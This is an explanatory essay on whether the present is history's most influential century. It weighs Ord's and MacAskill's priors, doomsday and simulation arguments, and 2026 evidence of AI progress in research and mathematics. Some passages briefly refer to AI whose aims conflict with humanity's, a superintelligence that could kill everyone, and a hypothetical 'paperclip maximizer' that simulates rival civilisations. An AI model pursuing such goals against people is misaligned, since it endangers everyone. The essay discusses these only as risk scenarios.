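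Nobody knows the real chance per century, so Ord uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for such cases. It starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the event has not happened in *n* periods, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, that puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1, which gives 1 in 4,002.

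Ord then argues for counting people instead of centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century amounts to roughly a twentieth of human history so far. That makes the probability of a decisive event in that century about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on the variant. Ord doesn't insist on these numbers. His main point is that a reasonable person could choose this prior, and that it is thousands of times higher than the 1 in 100,000 or lower that MacAskill had proposed.

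MacAskill replied that if a way of setting priors makes such an extraordinary claim look ordinary, he feels that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat." He gave several objections to support this.

One is that the rule gives silly answers about other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have had to put the chance of being the strongest person ever at 50%, even if they knew that billions of people would follow. Another is that the rule's probabilities don't add up. Suppose there will be exactly three people, and each in turn applies the rule to the claim that they are the most influential. The total probability is

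1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of the three must be the most influential. The rule is also sensitive to where the count begins. Starting from the Industrial Revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, it gives this century a 22% chance. Starting from the first farms, about 100 centuries ago, it gives 1%, and starting from the first mammals it gives less than one in a million.

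Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength. He would use it only where nobody knows how many people there will be, or where an event at one time rules out the same event later. Extinction and lock-in are like that, and they need not happen at all, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1. He said the starting point matters less if one counts people, because early populations were so small. He also finds MacAskill's own prior suspicious, because it seems to show, before anyone has looked at a single weapon or virus, that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century.

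Another commenter suggested a distinction that explains much of the disagreement, between the first time something happens and the time it happens most. The first year in which somebody was named Steve probably came early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Ord's prior fits the first occurrence of something, while MacAskill's fits its peak, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the most influential time is likely to be the time of some unrepeatable event.

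History so far is evidence against Ord's prior. If one counts by centuries, Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. Suppose someone had begun by giving equal weight to Ord's prior and to a rival on which such events are extremely rare. After 2,000 centuries without one, the weight on Ord's prior should have fallen from a half to about 1 in 2,000. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it was enough to rule it out. The evidence against the prior is weaker if one counts people instead, because so few people lived in those centuries.

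MacAskill came to agree that earlier generations deserve more weight than later ones, but the two still disagreed about how much more. If that weight is uncertain by a factor of thousands, a prior of one in a million trillion is far too precise to settle the question before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### The doomsday argument

MacAskill's reasoning resembles the older and gloomier doomsday argument, which John Leslie developed from lectures by the physicist Brandon Carter. It starts from your place in the order of human births. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, puts this at about 60 billionth and compares two possible totals for all humans who will ever live, 100 billion and 100 trillion. A random human would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of being number 60 billion under the smaller total, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance under the larger. Your birth rank is therefore 1,000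 times as probable if humanity ends soon, at the smaller total. If you first gave the smaller total only a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, the odds become 1,000 to 19, and you should be 98% sure that humanity will end soon.

Few people accept this, and a common reply adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption. It says that your own existence favours worlds with more observers in them, because they offer more chances to exist. The larger race has 1,000 times as many members, so the rule multiplies its odds by 1,000, and this exactly cancels the effect of birth rank. (Thomas relied on the same idea when he treated people's survival as evidence about how dangerous their planet is.)

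The physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, explain the cancellation with two roads that run north to south. One has 10 houses and the other has 1,000. Somebody picks a house at random from all 1,010, so it is almost certainly on the long road. You then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end. Each road has one seventh house, so the two roads are now equally likely, as they would have been if somebody had tossed a coin to choose between them. Leslie rejected this reasoning because he thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been souls waiting for bodies, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were going to be.

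The self-indication assumption also has an embarrassing consequence. Suppose physicists have narrowed their search to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and a cheap experiment would decide between them. Under the assumption, it seems a philosopher could tell them to skip the experiment, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely.

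Even if the self-indication assumption defeats the doomsday argument, it doesn't change MacAskill's prior. MacAskill accepts the assumption and still uses the prior. The doomsday argument uses your position to infer how many people there will be, whereas MacAskill takes that number as given and asks how likely you are to be among the most influential of those people. The assumption only changes the odds between populations of different sizes, so it doesn't affect *m*/*n* within a single population.

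The assumption does affect the choice between E(1/*N*) and 1/E(*N*), as Kiely's two-outcome example shows if every century has the same population. Before you know which century you live in, the self-indication assumption lowers the odds of a short future from 1:9 to 1:9,000, because the long future has 1,000 times as many people. The probability that you live in the most influential century is then 0.11%, exactly 1/E(*N*). If you then learn that you live in the first century, the odds return to 1:9 and the probability rises to 10.09%, because everyone in the short future lives in that century but only one person in 1,000 in the long future does. The shortcut, 1/E(*N*), is right for people who have no idea when they live, but we do know, so Mogensen's formula, E(1/*N*), is the right one for us.

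Mogensen describes a second doomsday argument, based on importance instead of birth rank. Suppose that ten billion people live through the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important as they are. If the human race totals 100 billion, they make up 10% of it. If it totals 100 trillion, they make up 0.01%. So being one of these important people is 1,000 times as probable if humanity ends soon, and a 5% chance of an early end again becomes 98%. He argues that the self-indication assumption cannot cancel this shift, because it already cancels what you learn from being here now, and using it again would count it twice.

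This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that the present is both decisive and the start of a vast future. One way out is to doubt that we are so important. Humanity may be in great danger while nobody has much power to change the outcome, in which case we are no more influential than the triceratops were when the asteroid hit. Mogensen isn't sure which conclusion to draw but leans towards this one.

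### Whether anyone has to accept these priors

Doomsday arguments and MacAskill's prior both depend on treating yourself as a randomly chosen person. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Adlam (2024) argues that you are never rationally required to do this when you are unsure only about which observer you are.

Most ordinary uncertainty about where or when you are is different. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a biological process determined when you woke, and a good estimate reflects how that process works. Adlam contrasts this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a villain called Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him, with the same memories and sensations, and so has to wonder whether he is Dr Evil or the duplicate. There are physical facts about how each of them came to exist, but no process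 placed a person in one body rather than the other. Since there is no such process for his probabilities to reflect, Adlam thinks he may divide them between the two possibilities as he likes.

A natural reply is that Dr Evil should divide his confidence evenly between the two possibilities because he has no reason to favour either. Adlam answers that what counts as an even split depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a needle dropped on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long will cross a crack 64% of the time if every angle is equally likely. If instead every distance the needle could span across the boards is equally likely, it will cross a crack 50% of the time. We can find out which assumption is right by watching how dropped needles land, but there is nothing comparable to observe in Dr Evil's case.

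Betting doesn't settle the matter either. Adlam imagines that five copies of you are assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then sleep for a year and are fed in proportion to their numbers. On waking, before they can tell how heavy they are, they all have to bet on which number they have. If you want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. If you think copies count in proportion to their weight, they should bet on 10, as long as the copy with the 10 ends up more than twice as heavy as a copy with a 1. Nothing in the set-up makes one of these bets more rational than the other. On Adlam's view, the probabilities are only a measure of how much you care about each copy.

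Adlam names the doomsday argument as one of her targets, but it is unclear how far her argument applies. Her strict definition covers only observers whose experiences are indistinguishable, and nobody alive today is likely to confuse their life with that of a medieval farmer or a settler near another star. In a note about simulations, she says that when observers differ, people can reason from their own experience, and the number of observers in each group matters much less. The same reply seems to work here. We know we live among nuclear weapons and fast computers, so we can ask directly how much influence people in that situation are likely to have.

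If that is right, nobody has to start from one in a million trillion, though the argument doesn't justify starting from a high number. Ord's prior avoids the objection because it concerns when an event happens, not which person you are. But as with the needle, the answer depends on what you count. Counting centuries gives 1 in 2,002, and counting people gives 1 in 20. The solution is again to look at what produces the event. Asteroids strike at a fairly steady rate, so years are the right thing to count. People make engineered viruses and thinking machines, and can do so only after they have learned how.

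## Evidence that this period is decisive, and how often such evidence misleads

Nobody could build a thinking machine or engineer a virus until quite recently, so the present is worth studying more closely than a century picked at random. How much this evidence should change anyone's mind depends partly on how often a period seems decisive when it isn't.

### Growth that cannot last

The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year. MacAskill considers this the best reason to think our time unusually influential, because nothing like it can go on for long. Suppose growth slowed to 2% a year and stayed there. Output would double every 35 years, and after 10,000 years it would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large as it is now. Divided among all the atoms in the galaxy, that would be 10¹⁹ times the present output of the whole world for each atom. (MacAskill credits the argument to Robin Hanson.)

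Growth was very slow before the Industrial Revolution, so fast growth has to be a brief episode between two long, slow stretches. If humanity's future depends on how people handle a few inventions, such as AI or some terrible weapon, then a decisive event is more likely to occur in a period of rapid invention. MacAskill points out that someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should also think there is at least a 10% chance that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

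But 10,000 years is 100 centuries, and the argument gives no reason to favor ours over the others. Spread evenly, the 10% comes to 1 in 1,000 for each century. That is 10,000 times 1 in ten million, which is one century's share of the billion years the Earth should stay habitable. It still doesn't help a donor decide whether people in 2026 have more influence than people in 2300, because both dates may well fall in the fast period. MacAskill adds that fast growth could even reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future, since long projects are harder to plan when conditions keep changing.

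### One planet

The present is also unusual because everyone lives on one planet. If people eventually settle other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after that, in a civilisation that is harder to destroy and harder to influence. Parfit warned in his Oxford talk that a really large asteroid could end human history while we are all in one place. MacAskill adds that today's population and economy are tiny compared with those of a galactic civilisation, so a given sum of money is a larger share of the total. He also points out that people can now speak to almost anyone alive without delay, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

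Parfit's asteroid example is the weakest part of this case. MacAskill puts the risk of a major collision at about 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in a million per century, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes far higher, at one in six this century. But almost two-thirds of that risk came from AI with aims that conflict with ours, and settling a second planet would do little to protect us from a superintelligent machine that could kill everyone on this one.

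A high risk makes a century decisive only if the risk later falls. If every century carried a one in six risk, the chance of lasting 50 centuries would be (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000, and we would almost certainly have no long future to influence. Ord, like the astronomer Carl Sagan before him, believes we are in a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before gaining the wisdom to control it. That view depends on people later gaining enough wisdom to reduce the risk.

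The advantages of size and easy communication don't depend on asteroids, but they may last a long time. MacAskill thinks slower growth and shrinking populations could keep people mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread over the inner solar system could stay in touch, because light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. He concludes that living on one planet should greatly raise the probability that we are unusually influential, though again this is stronger evidence for the influence of a long period than for that of our own lifetimes.

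### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 essay, uses facts like these to answer people who find talk of a decisive century too wild to take seriously. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He expected AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology, with a probability of about two-thirds by 2100. If that happened, he saw at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives

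2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

or 17%. His overall range for this being the most important century, in one sense or another, was 15% to 30%.

Karnofsky accepts that this looks absurd next to a prior of 1 in ten million, but he thinks that prior ignores too much. He says it would be reasonable to see a 10% chance that people or their successors launch a galactic civilisation within 10,000 years, which gives an average century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. MacAskill's argument from growth leads to the same figure, although the two men disagree about the conclusion. Raising 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 176, and raising it to 30% takes about 428. That is much less evidence than the original prior required, but still more than the factor of 100 that counts as decisive in statistics.

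Karnofsky's other argument is that AI research is young. If people had been trying to build thinking machines for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. They have been trying only since about 1956, so the next few decades will account for a large share of all the work done on the problem by then. A report from his foundation used only the length and scale of the effort, and the fact that nobody had yet succeeded, to estimate the chance that AI would match human abilities in general. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Those figures are lower than his own, but even without considering what AI can do, they don't make early success look outlandish.

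### What AI could do by late 2026

MacAskill complained in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) that the case for a decisive century rested on informal arguments, with no data and few trends to extrapolate. This is no longer true, at least for AI.

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The tasks mostly involve software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

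The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of time are not equally hard to achieve. Tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

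Work inside companies is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the length of the tasks. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a horizon of roughly three hours instead of 27. But progress was still very fast. The success rate on those tasks had doubled from 23% in March, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13% to 35%.

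The change in mathematics has been more sudden. In August 2026 a METR note, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), counted three problems from several famous lists that people had solved with AI that year. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that these included 90 of the 500 top-ranked open problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many people considered the most famous open problem. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to topontiki.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026). In early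 December djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, which is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025 and compares with a previous full-year record of four.

Results such as the theorem about prime numbers matter here because Karnofsky's argument depends on machines that can do research, including research on better machines. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed is some sign of that too, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help, but outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

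Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work, because a computer can check a proof. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction is closer to those tasks than to proving a theorem.

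Suppose progress like that of 2026 had a 50% chance of happening by now if AI is going to settle humanity's future this century, and a 5% chance if AI is going to be one more useful technology. The Bayes factor in favor of a decisive period would then be 10. These numbers are invented, and someone who was more surprised by 2026 might choose a larger factor. But it would be a mistake to assign separate factors of 10 to the time horizons, the theorems and the faster research, and multiply them to get 1,000, because all three come mainly from the same improvement in the same models.

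### The slowdown since 1970

Some people think the period of greatest change is already over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed life far more than the decades since. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer imagines someone travelling from 1910 to 1960 in the United States. They would find that most homes now had electricity, running water, a refrigerator and a telephone, and that infant mortality had fallen from about 15% to 2.6%. Someone travelling from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things, and infant mortality down to 0.6%. DeBoer thinks this slowdown makes a coming leap less credible.

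His comparison still works for household life in 2026. A visitor from 2010 would recognise the kitchen and the car, and productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far. His low expectations of AI have held up much less well. He thought most of the possibilities that excited people would never happen, and that the vast majority wouldn't be particularly transformative if they did. Since then, about 10,000 AI agents have worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Topontiki.gr reports that the French Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said OpenAI's October release had wiped out his research field.

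Karnofsky also disputes the idea that steady or slowing growth is normal. Growth has been fairly stable for about 200 years, but over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated. One model that extends this longer trend predicts explosive growth, which Karnofsky defines as more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. He admits there are good reasons not to rely on this model. A curve fitted to ancient economies is a weak basis for predicting a particular decade.

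Comfort is a poor measure of a period's influence. The hydrogen bomb did not make homes more comfortable, but it gave a few governments the power to kill hundreds of millions of people. Gordon's evidence is more damaging to the argument from growth. If rapid change makes a period influential, and change was fastest between 1870 and 1970, then the best candidate for the most influential century may already be over.

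### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's main positive argument for a later hinge is that influence has been rising and should keep rising. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future. This person probably believed that witches could raise storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They had no idea how long humanity might last, could do nothing about an asteroid, and thought slavery was natural. We would rather this person had passed their money on to us. The same is true to a lesser degree of someone in 1970, who had not heard of nuclear winter. Our own knowledge of science and ethics must also have large gaps, so people in 2300 will probably be able to do more good with our money than we can.

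Mogensen objects that MacAskill's examples show that people today are unusually influential compared with earlier generations, but not that influence rose steadily throughout history. He adds that MacAskill's own reasoning about priors should also make us suspicious of a claim that we are more influential than everyone before us. And he argues that earlier people have an obvious advantage over later ones, because causes come before effects. For example, whoever shaped a religion in its first century influenced everyone who later grew up in it.

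MacAskill can reply that his measure leaves out investment, which for him includes time spent creating future altruists. Mogensen finds the line between spending and investment hard to draw. MacAskill seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending, but he counts work to increase the number of altruists as investment, although that also changes values. If investment meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, people who care most about the distant future would always be investing and would never have to choose between spending and saving.

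He also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong things. Suppose a pound spent directly did one unit of good in 1600, ten in 1900 and 100 today, and a pound invested did just as much good on each date. Direct spending would have become 100 times more effective, but no donor on those dates would have had a reason to prefer saving. A donor choosing between spending and saving needs to know which does more good now, and can't learn that from a rising trend in one of them.

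Even if Mogensen is wrong, the trend can continue only while there are people free to act on what they learn. A better-informed donor in 2300 is no use if humanity has died out or someone has permanently set civilisation's values by then. People who think the present is decisive believe one of these could happen soon, so they would expect the trend to end. MacAskill's argument is strongest against people who see no particular danger in the next few decades, who were already unlikely to believe in a hinge.

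### One moment in ten thousand ages

In the third century BC the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once. In a translation that MacAskill quotes, Li Si told him, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The king took the advice and in 221 BC became the first emperor of a unified China, but his dynasty collapsed about 15 years later.

Li Si was right that the moment mattered enormously, since later dynasties rebuilt the unified empire and China had emperors until 1912. He was wrong only if he meant that no later moment would matter as much. The same goes for several of the periods that MacAskill lists as having seemed momentous, including the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution. It would have been wrong to call any of them the most influential time ever, but people who thought they were living through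 a decisive period were arguably correct.

Predictions of the end of the world are clearer failures. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot 2026) mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that it was near. In the first century some Jews saw Simon bar Giora, who led a revolt against Rome, as a possible messiah. Tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Such a list can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record the end of the world, but many of these prophets also promised an age of peace and plenty, which people could have recorded if it had come.

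Thelot finds the same story in warnings about AI, in which the world is in a bad state, a prophet announces a great change, disaster threatens everyone, a saviour intervenes, and paradise follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings deserve attention more as expressions of old anxieties than as guides to policy. But Crookes told much the same story about wheat in 1898, with chemists as the saviours, and the need for nitrogen was real even though his date was wrong. Warnings about nuclear war fit the pattern too. If a warning resembles an old prophecy, that is a reason to ask for evidence, but we still have to examine the evidence we are given.

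Many people still expect the world to end soon. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 39% said they believed humanity was living in the end times. In a 2012 Ipsos poll of about 16,000 people in 21 countries, about one in seven expected the world to end during their lifetime. Most of these people were not thinking about time horizons or engineered viruses. If so many people believe this in ordinary years, its popularity in 2026 is weak evidence that this period is decisive.

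Forecasts about technology have a mixed record. MacAskill lists trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops among the inventions that people thought more dangerous than they were, though he calls these anecdotes and would like to see a proper study. Leaded petrol and asbestos were more dangerous than people thought. AI has had at least one clear false alarm, in 1965, when Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But Karnofsky rejects the idea that experts have constantly predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI. He points out that few of them expected it soon after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

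When change is accelerating, we have a further reason to expect false alarms. An Anthropic researcher called OpenAI's release of 6 October "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has at least as good a claim to the title, came less than seven weeks later. If each century matters more than the one before, people in every century can correctly say that theirs matters more than any earlier one, but in every century except the final one they will be wrong to add that it matters more than any to come.

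### How far a factor of 100 goes

MacAskill turns the history of false alarms into a calculation. He grants that if this were the most influential century, we would certainly see strong signs of it. He then supposes that in only one of the past 100 centuries would people have seen equally strong signs and been wrong. The Bayes factor is therefore at most

1 / 0.01 = 100

If a decisive century would certainly look decisive, and one in 100 other centuries would too, then looking decisive multiplies the odds by 100. Prior odds of 1 to 99,999 become 100 to 99,999, so a probability of 1 in 100,000 rises only to about 1 in 1,000. William MacAskill considers one misleading century in 100 a cautious assumption, given how many periods have seemed momentous. His own final estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up".

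The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior and the rate of false alarms. It uses MacAskill's assumption that a decisive century would always look decisive.

| Prior for this century | One century in 100 misleads | One in ten misleads | One in two misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (an equal share of a billion years) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill in 2019) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
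| 1 in 1,000 (from the argument about growth) | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord's rule, counting people) | 84% | 34% | 10% |

With a factor of 100, someone who starts from Ord's prior should be fairly sure that the century is decisive, while someone whose prior is spread evenly over a billion years should still dismiss the idea. Ord's figure is for an event such as extinction or lock-in, so the last row concerns a slightly different claim. Most of the disagreement comes from the priors, and no plausible amount of evidence from one year of AI progress will remove it.

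The 1 in 1,000 prior in the third row already uses the fact that growth is unusually fast, so it shouldn't be combined with the factor of 100 from the first column. The false alarms should come from other fast-growing centuries, not from the Stone Age. There have been only two or three of those, and all of them felt momentous. On this view, the last column is the right one to use, and the answer is 0.2%. DeBoer makes a similar complaint that Scott Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s as much reason as we have to believe they lived in extraordinary times.

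Someone who thinks this period is decisive can reply that this lumps together very different kinds of evidence. People in the 1860s had railways and the telegraph, but no weapon that could threaten the whole species and no machine that could do research. If the evidence is that people now have both, then no earlier century offers a false alarm. That is true, but it doesn't make the false-alarm rate zero, because any period is unique if it is described in enough detail. People in the 1860s could also have pointed out that no earlier century had the telegraph.

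The details should count if they have a known connection with extinction or lock-in. Nuclear weapons have one, because it is clear how they could kill enormous numbers of people, but the telegraph doesn't. Machines that speed up their own development probably have one too, though the evidence for that is newer and partly secret. These are good reasons to prefer a factor above 2 for the present century, but much weaker reasons to think that no later century will have even more powerful machines and more dangerous weapons.

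### Why people's own time looks special

MacAskill suspects two biases in particular. People can see the importance of current events more easily than that of inventions nobody has thought of yet, and they look for arguments that support what they already believe. He suspects himself of the second bias too, because he wants the world to do more to prevent human extinction and it would suit him if other people thought the risk was high.

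Survey evidence supports the idea that people overrate what is close to them. For *We Made History* (2018), Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country was responsible for. The countries' average answers added up to 1,156%, although the total for all the countries in the world can't exceed 100%. Some of the excess probably comes from difficulty with small percentages rather than vanity. Nobody can survey people from 35 different centuries, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to be more modest about their own era than about their own country.

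People also treat the present as the point at which change stops. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past ten years but expected to change little in the next ten. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now. If people make the same mistake about history, they will see how much their century differs from the last but underestimate how different the next will be.

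In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." Scientists who could take their time accepted about 15% of these false explanations, and those who had only about three seconds accepted about 29%. The scientists did better than students, but they still seemed to fall back on purpose when they had little time to think. "AI arrived so that somebody could do the work" has the same form. But the experiment was about nature, so we can't infer from it how often people make this mistake about history, where somebody really did intend many of the events.

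Working close to a technology may also distort judgement. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, Infobae reports, while METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. The figures measure different things, since a programmer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a computer to become free. But METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into them.

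None of this refutes the claim that the period is decisive. Suppose 90% of people would believe they lived in a decisive period if they did, and 40% would believe it if they did not. The belief then has a Bayes factor of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 in favor of the claim. A stronger bias would raise the 40% and bring the factor closer to 1. The factor would fall below 1 only if people held the belief less often when it was true than when it was false, and none of these experiments suggests that.

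Karnofsky makes a similar point about people who say their cause is hugely important. He thinks most of them must be wrong, but that one still has to ask whether some have better arguments than the rest. He adds that anyone who has read far into his series is in a good position to judge. Those readers have seen the arguments, but they are also the people most likely to have found the idea attractive from the start. It is safer to put more weight on evidence that doesn't depend on how people feel about their own time, such as the number of nuclear warheads or the length of the tasks that machines can complete.

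## Whether an important era suggests a simulation

In his talk *Why Now?* (2012), Jaan Tallinn, who launched Skype, describes his amazement at living just before what might be the biggest event in the history of the universe. He became suspicious, he explains, because someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 10 should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of 1 in 10⁶⁰ should assume they have misunderstood the rules. MacAskill also started from the improbability of our position and concluded that our time is probably less important than it looks, whereas Tallinn suggests that it is less rare. If computer simulations contain huge numbers of people who also seem to live in the early twenty-first century, seeming to live then is not surprising.

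### From Bostrom to Tallinn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. As he restates it in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), at least one of three claims is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it becomes technologically mature, mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

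The argument assumes that a computer can run a conscious mind. A mature civilisation would have enormous computing power. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate every thought humans have ever had by using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. So if even a few civilisations wanted to simulate their ancestors, simulated people could greatly outnumber the originals. Nobody could tell from their own experience which group they belonged to, and if everyone guessed that they were an original, nearly all would be wrong.

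Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, and thinks that most people who find it obvious which of his three propositions is true are overconfident. His argument doesn't depend on our era being important, and would apply equally to the thirteenth century if later civilisations were interested in simulating the people of that time.

Tallinn added a reason to simulate our era in particular. He imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that wants to communicate with others like it. They may be so far away that no signal could reach them. It could simulate them instead, but it would first have to find out what they are like, so it searches through the histories that might produce them, using what programmers call a tree search. To save computing power, it runs any past that several histories share only once, then goes back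 a little way and lets events turn out differently.

Suppose a simulator runs history once up to 1800, continues it in ten different ways to 1900, continues each of those in ten ways to 2000, and does the same again for the twenty-first century. It will have simulated one Stone Age, ten nineteenth centuries, 100 twentieth centuries and 1,000 twenty-first centuries. Most of the simulated people will live close to the arrival of superintelligence.

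Later writers proposed less friendly motives. *Our Reality*, a LessWrong essay, proposes that the simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", the standard name for an AI that pursues its own goal with no concern for people. To prepare for rivals it may meet as it spreads through space, it simulates many species that evolve and build AI, and sees what kinds of AI they produce. The results help it decide how much of its resources to put into weapons and what it could trade.

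Another LessWrong essay, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, turns this into an argument about individuals. At least 100 billion people have lived, and perhaps 1,000 were the first to try to influence how superintelligence turns out. If nobody is simulating us, the chance of being one of them is 1 in 100 million. But a simulator would want to simulate those people's thoughts repeatedly, because small changes in them could alter the result.

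### Counting the observers

An example shows the difference between two inferences that these writers tend to conflate. Suppose 100 billion unsimulated people live before the run-up to AI, 10 billion during it and 10 trillion after. Their civilisation either runs no simulations or runs 1,000 simulations of the run-up, each with 10 billion conscious people.

| People, in billions | No simulations | 1,000 simulations |
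|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, before the run-up | 100 | 100 |
| Unsimulated, during the run-up | 10 | 10 |
| Unsimulated, after the run-up | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulated, during the run-up | 0 | 10,000 |
| Share who seem to live in the run-up | 0.1% | 49.8% |

Bostrom's inference takes the existence of the simulations as given. If you seem to live in the run-up, you are then one of 10,010 billion people, of whom 10,000 billion are simulated, so the probability that you are simulated is 99.9%.

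Tallinn's listeners may also want to infer that the simulations exist from finding themselves in the run-up. Under the self-sampling assumption, with everyone in the table as the reference class, the probability of finding themselves there is 49.8% if there are simulations and 0.1% if there are none, which gives a Bayes factor of about 500. Someone who had given such simulations a probability of 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 5%.

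The factor depends heavily on how we count observers. If the reference class contains only people who seem to live in the run-up, everyone in it is certain to find themselves there, and the factor is 1. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers in your situation, the factor is 1,001. It would be the same for people in a medieval fishing village if somebody had simulated the village 1,000 times, so under this assumption an era's importance matters only because it might make simulations of that era more common.

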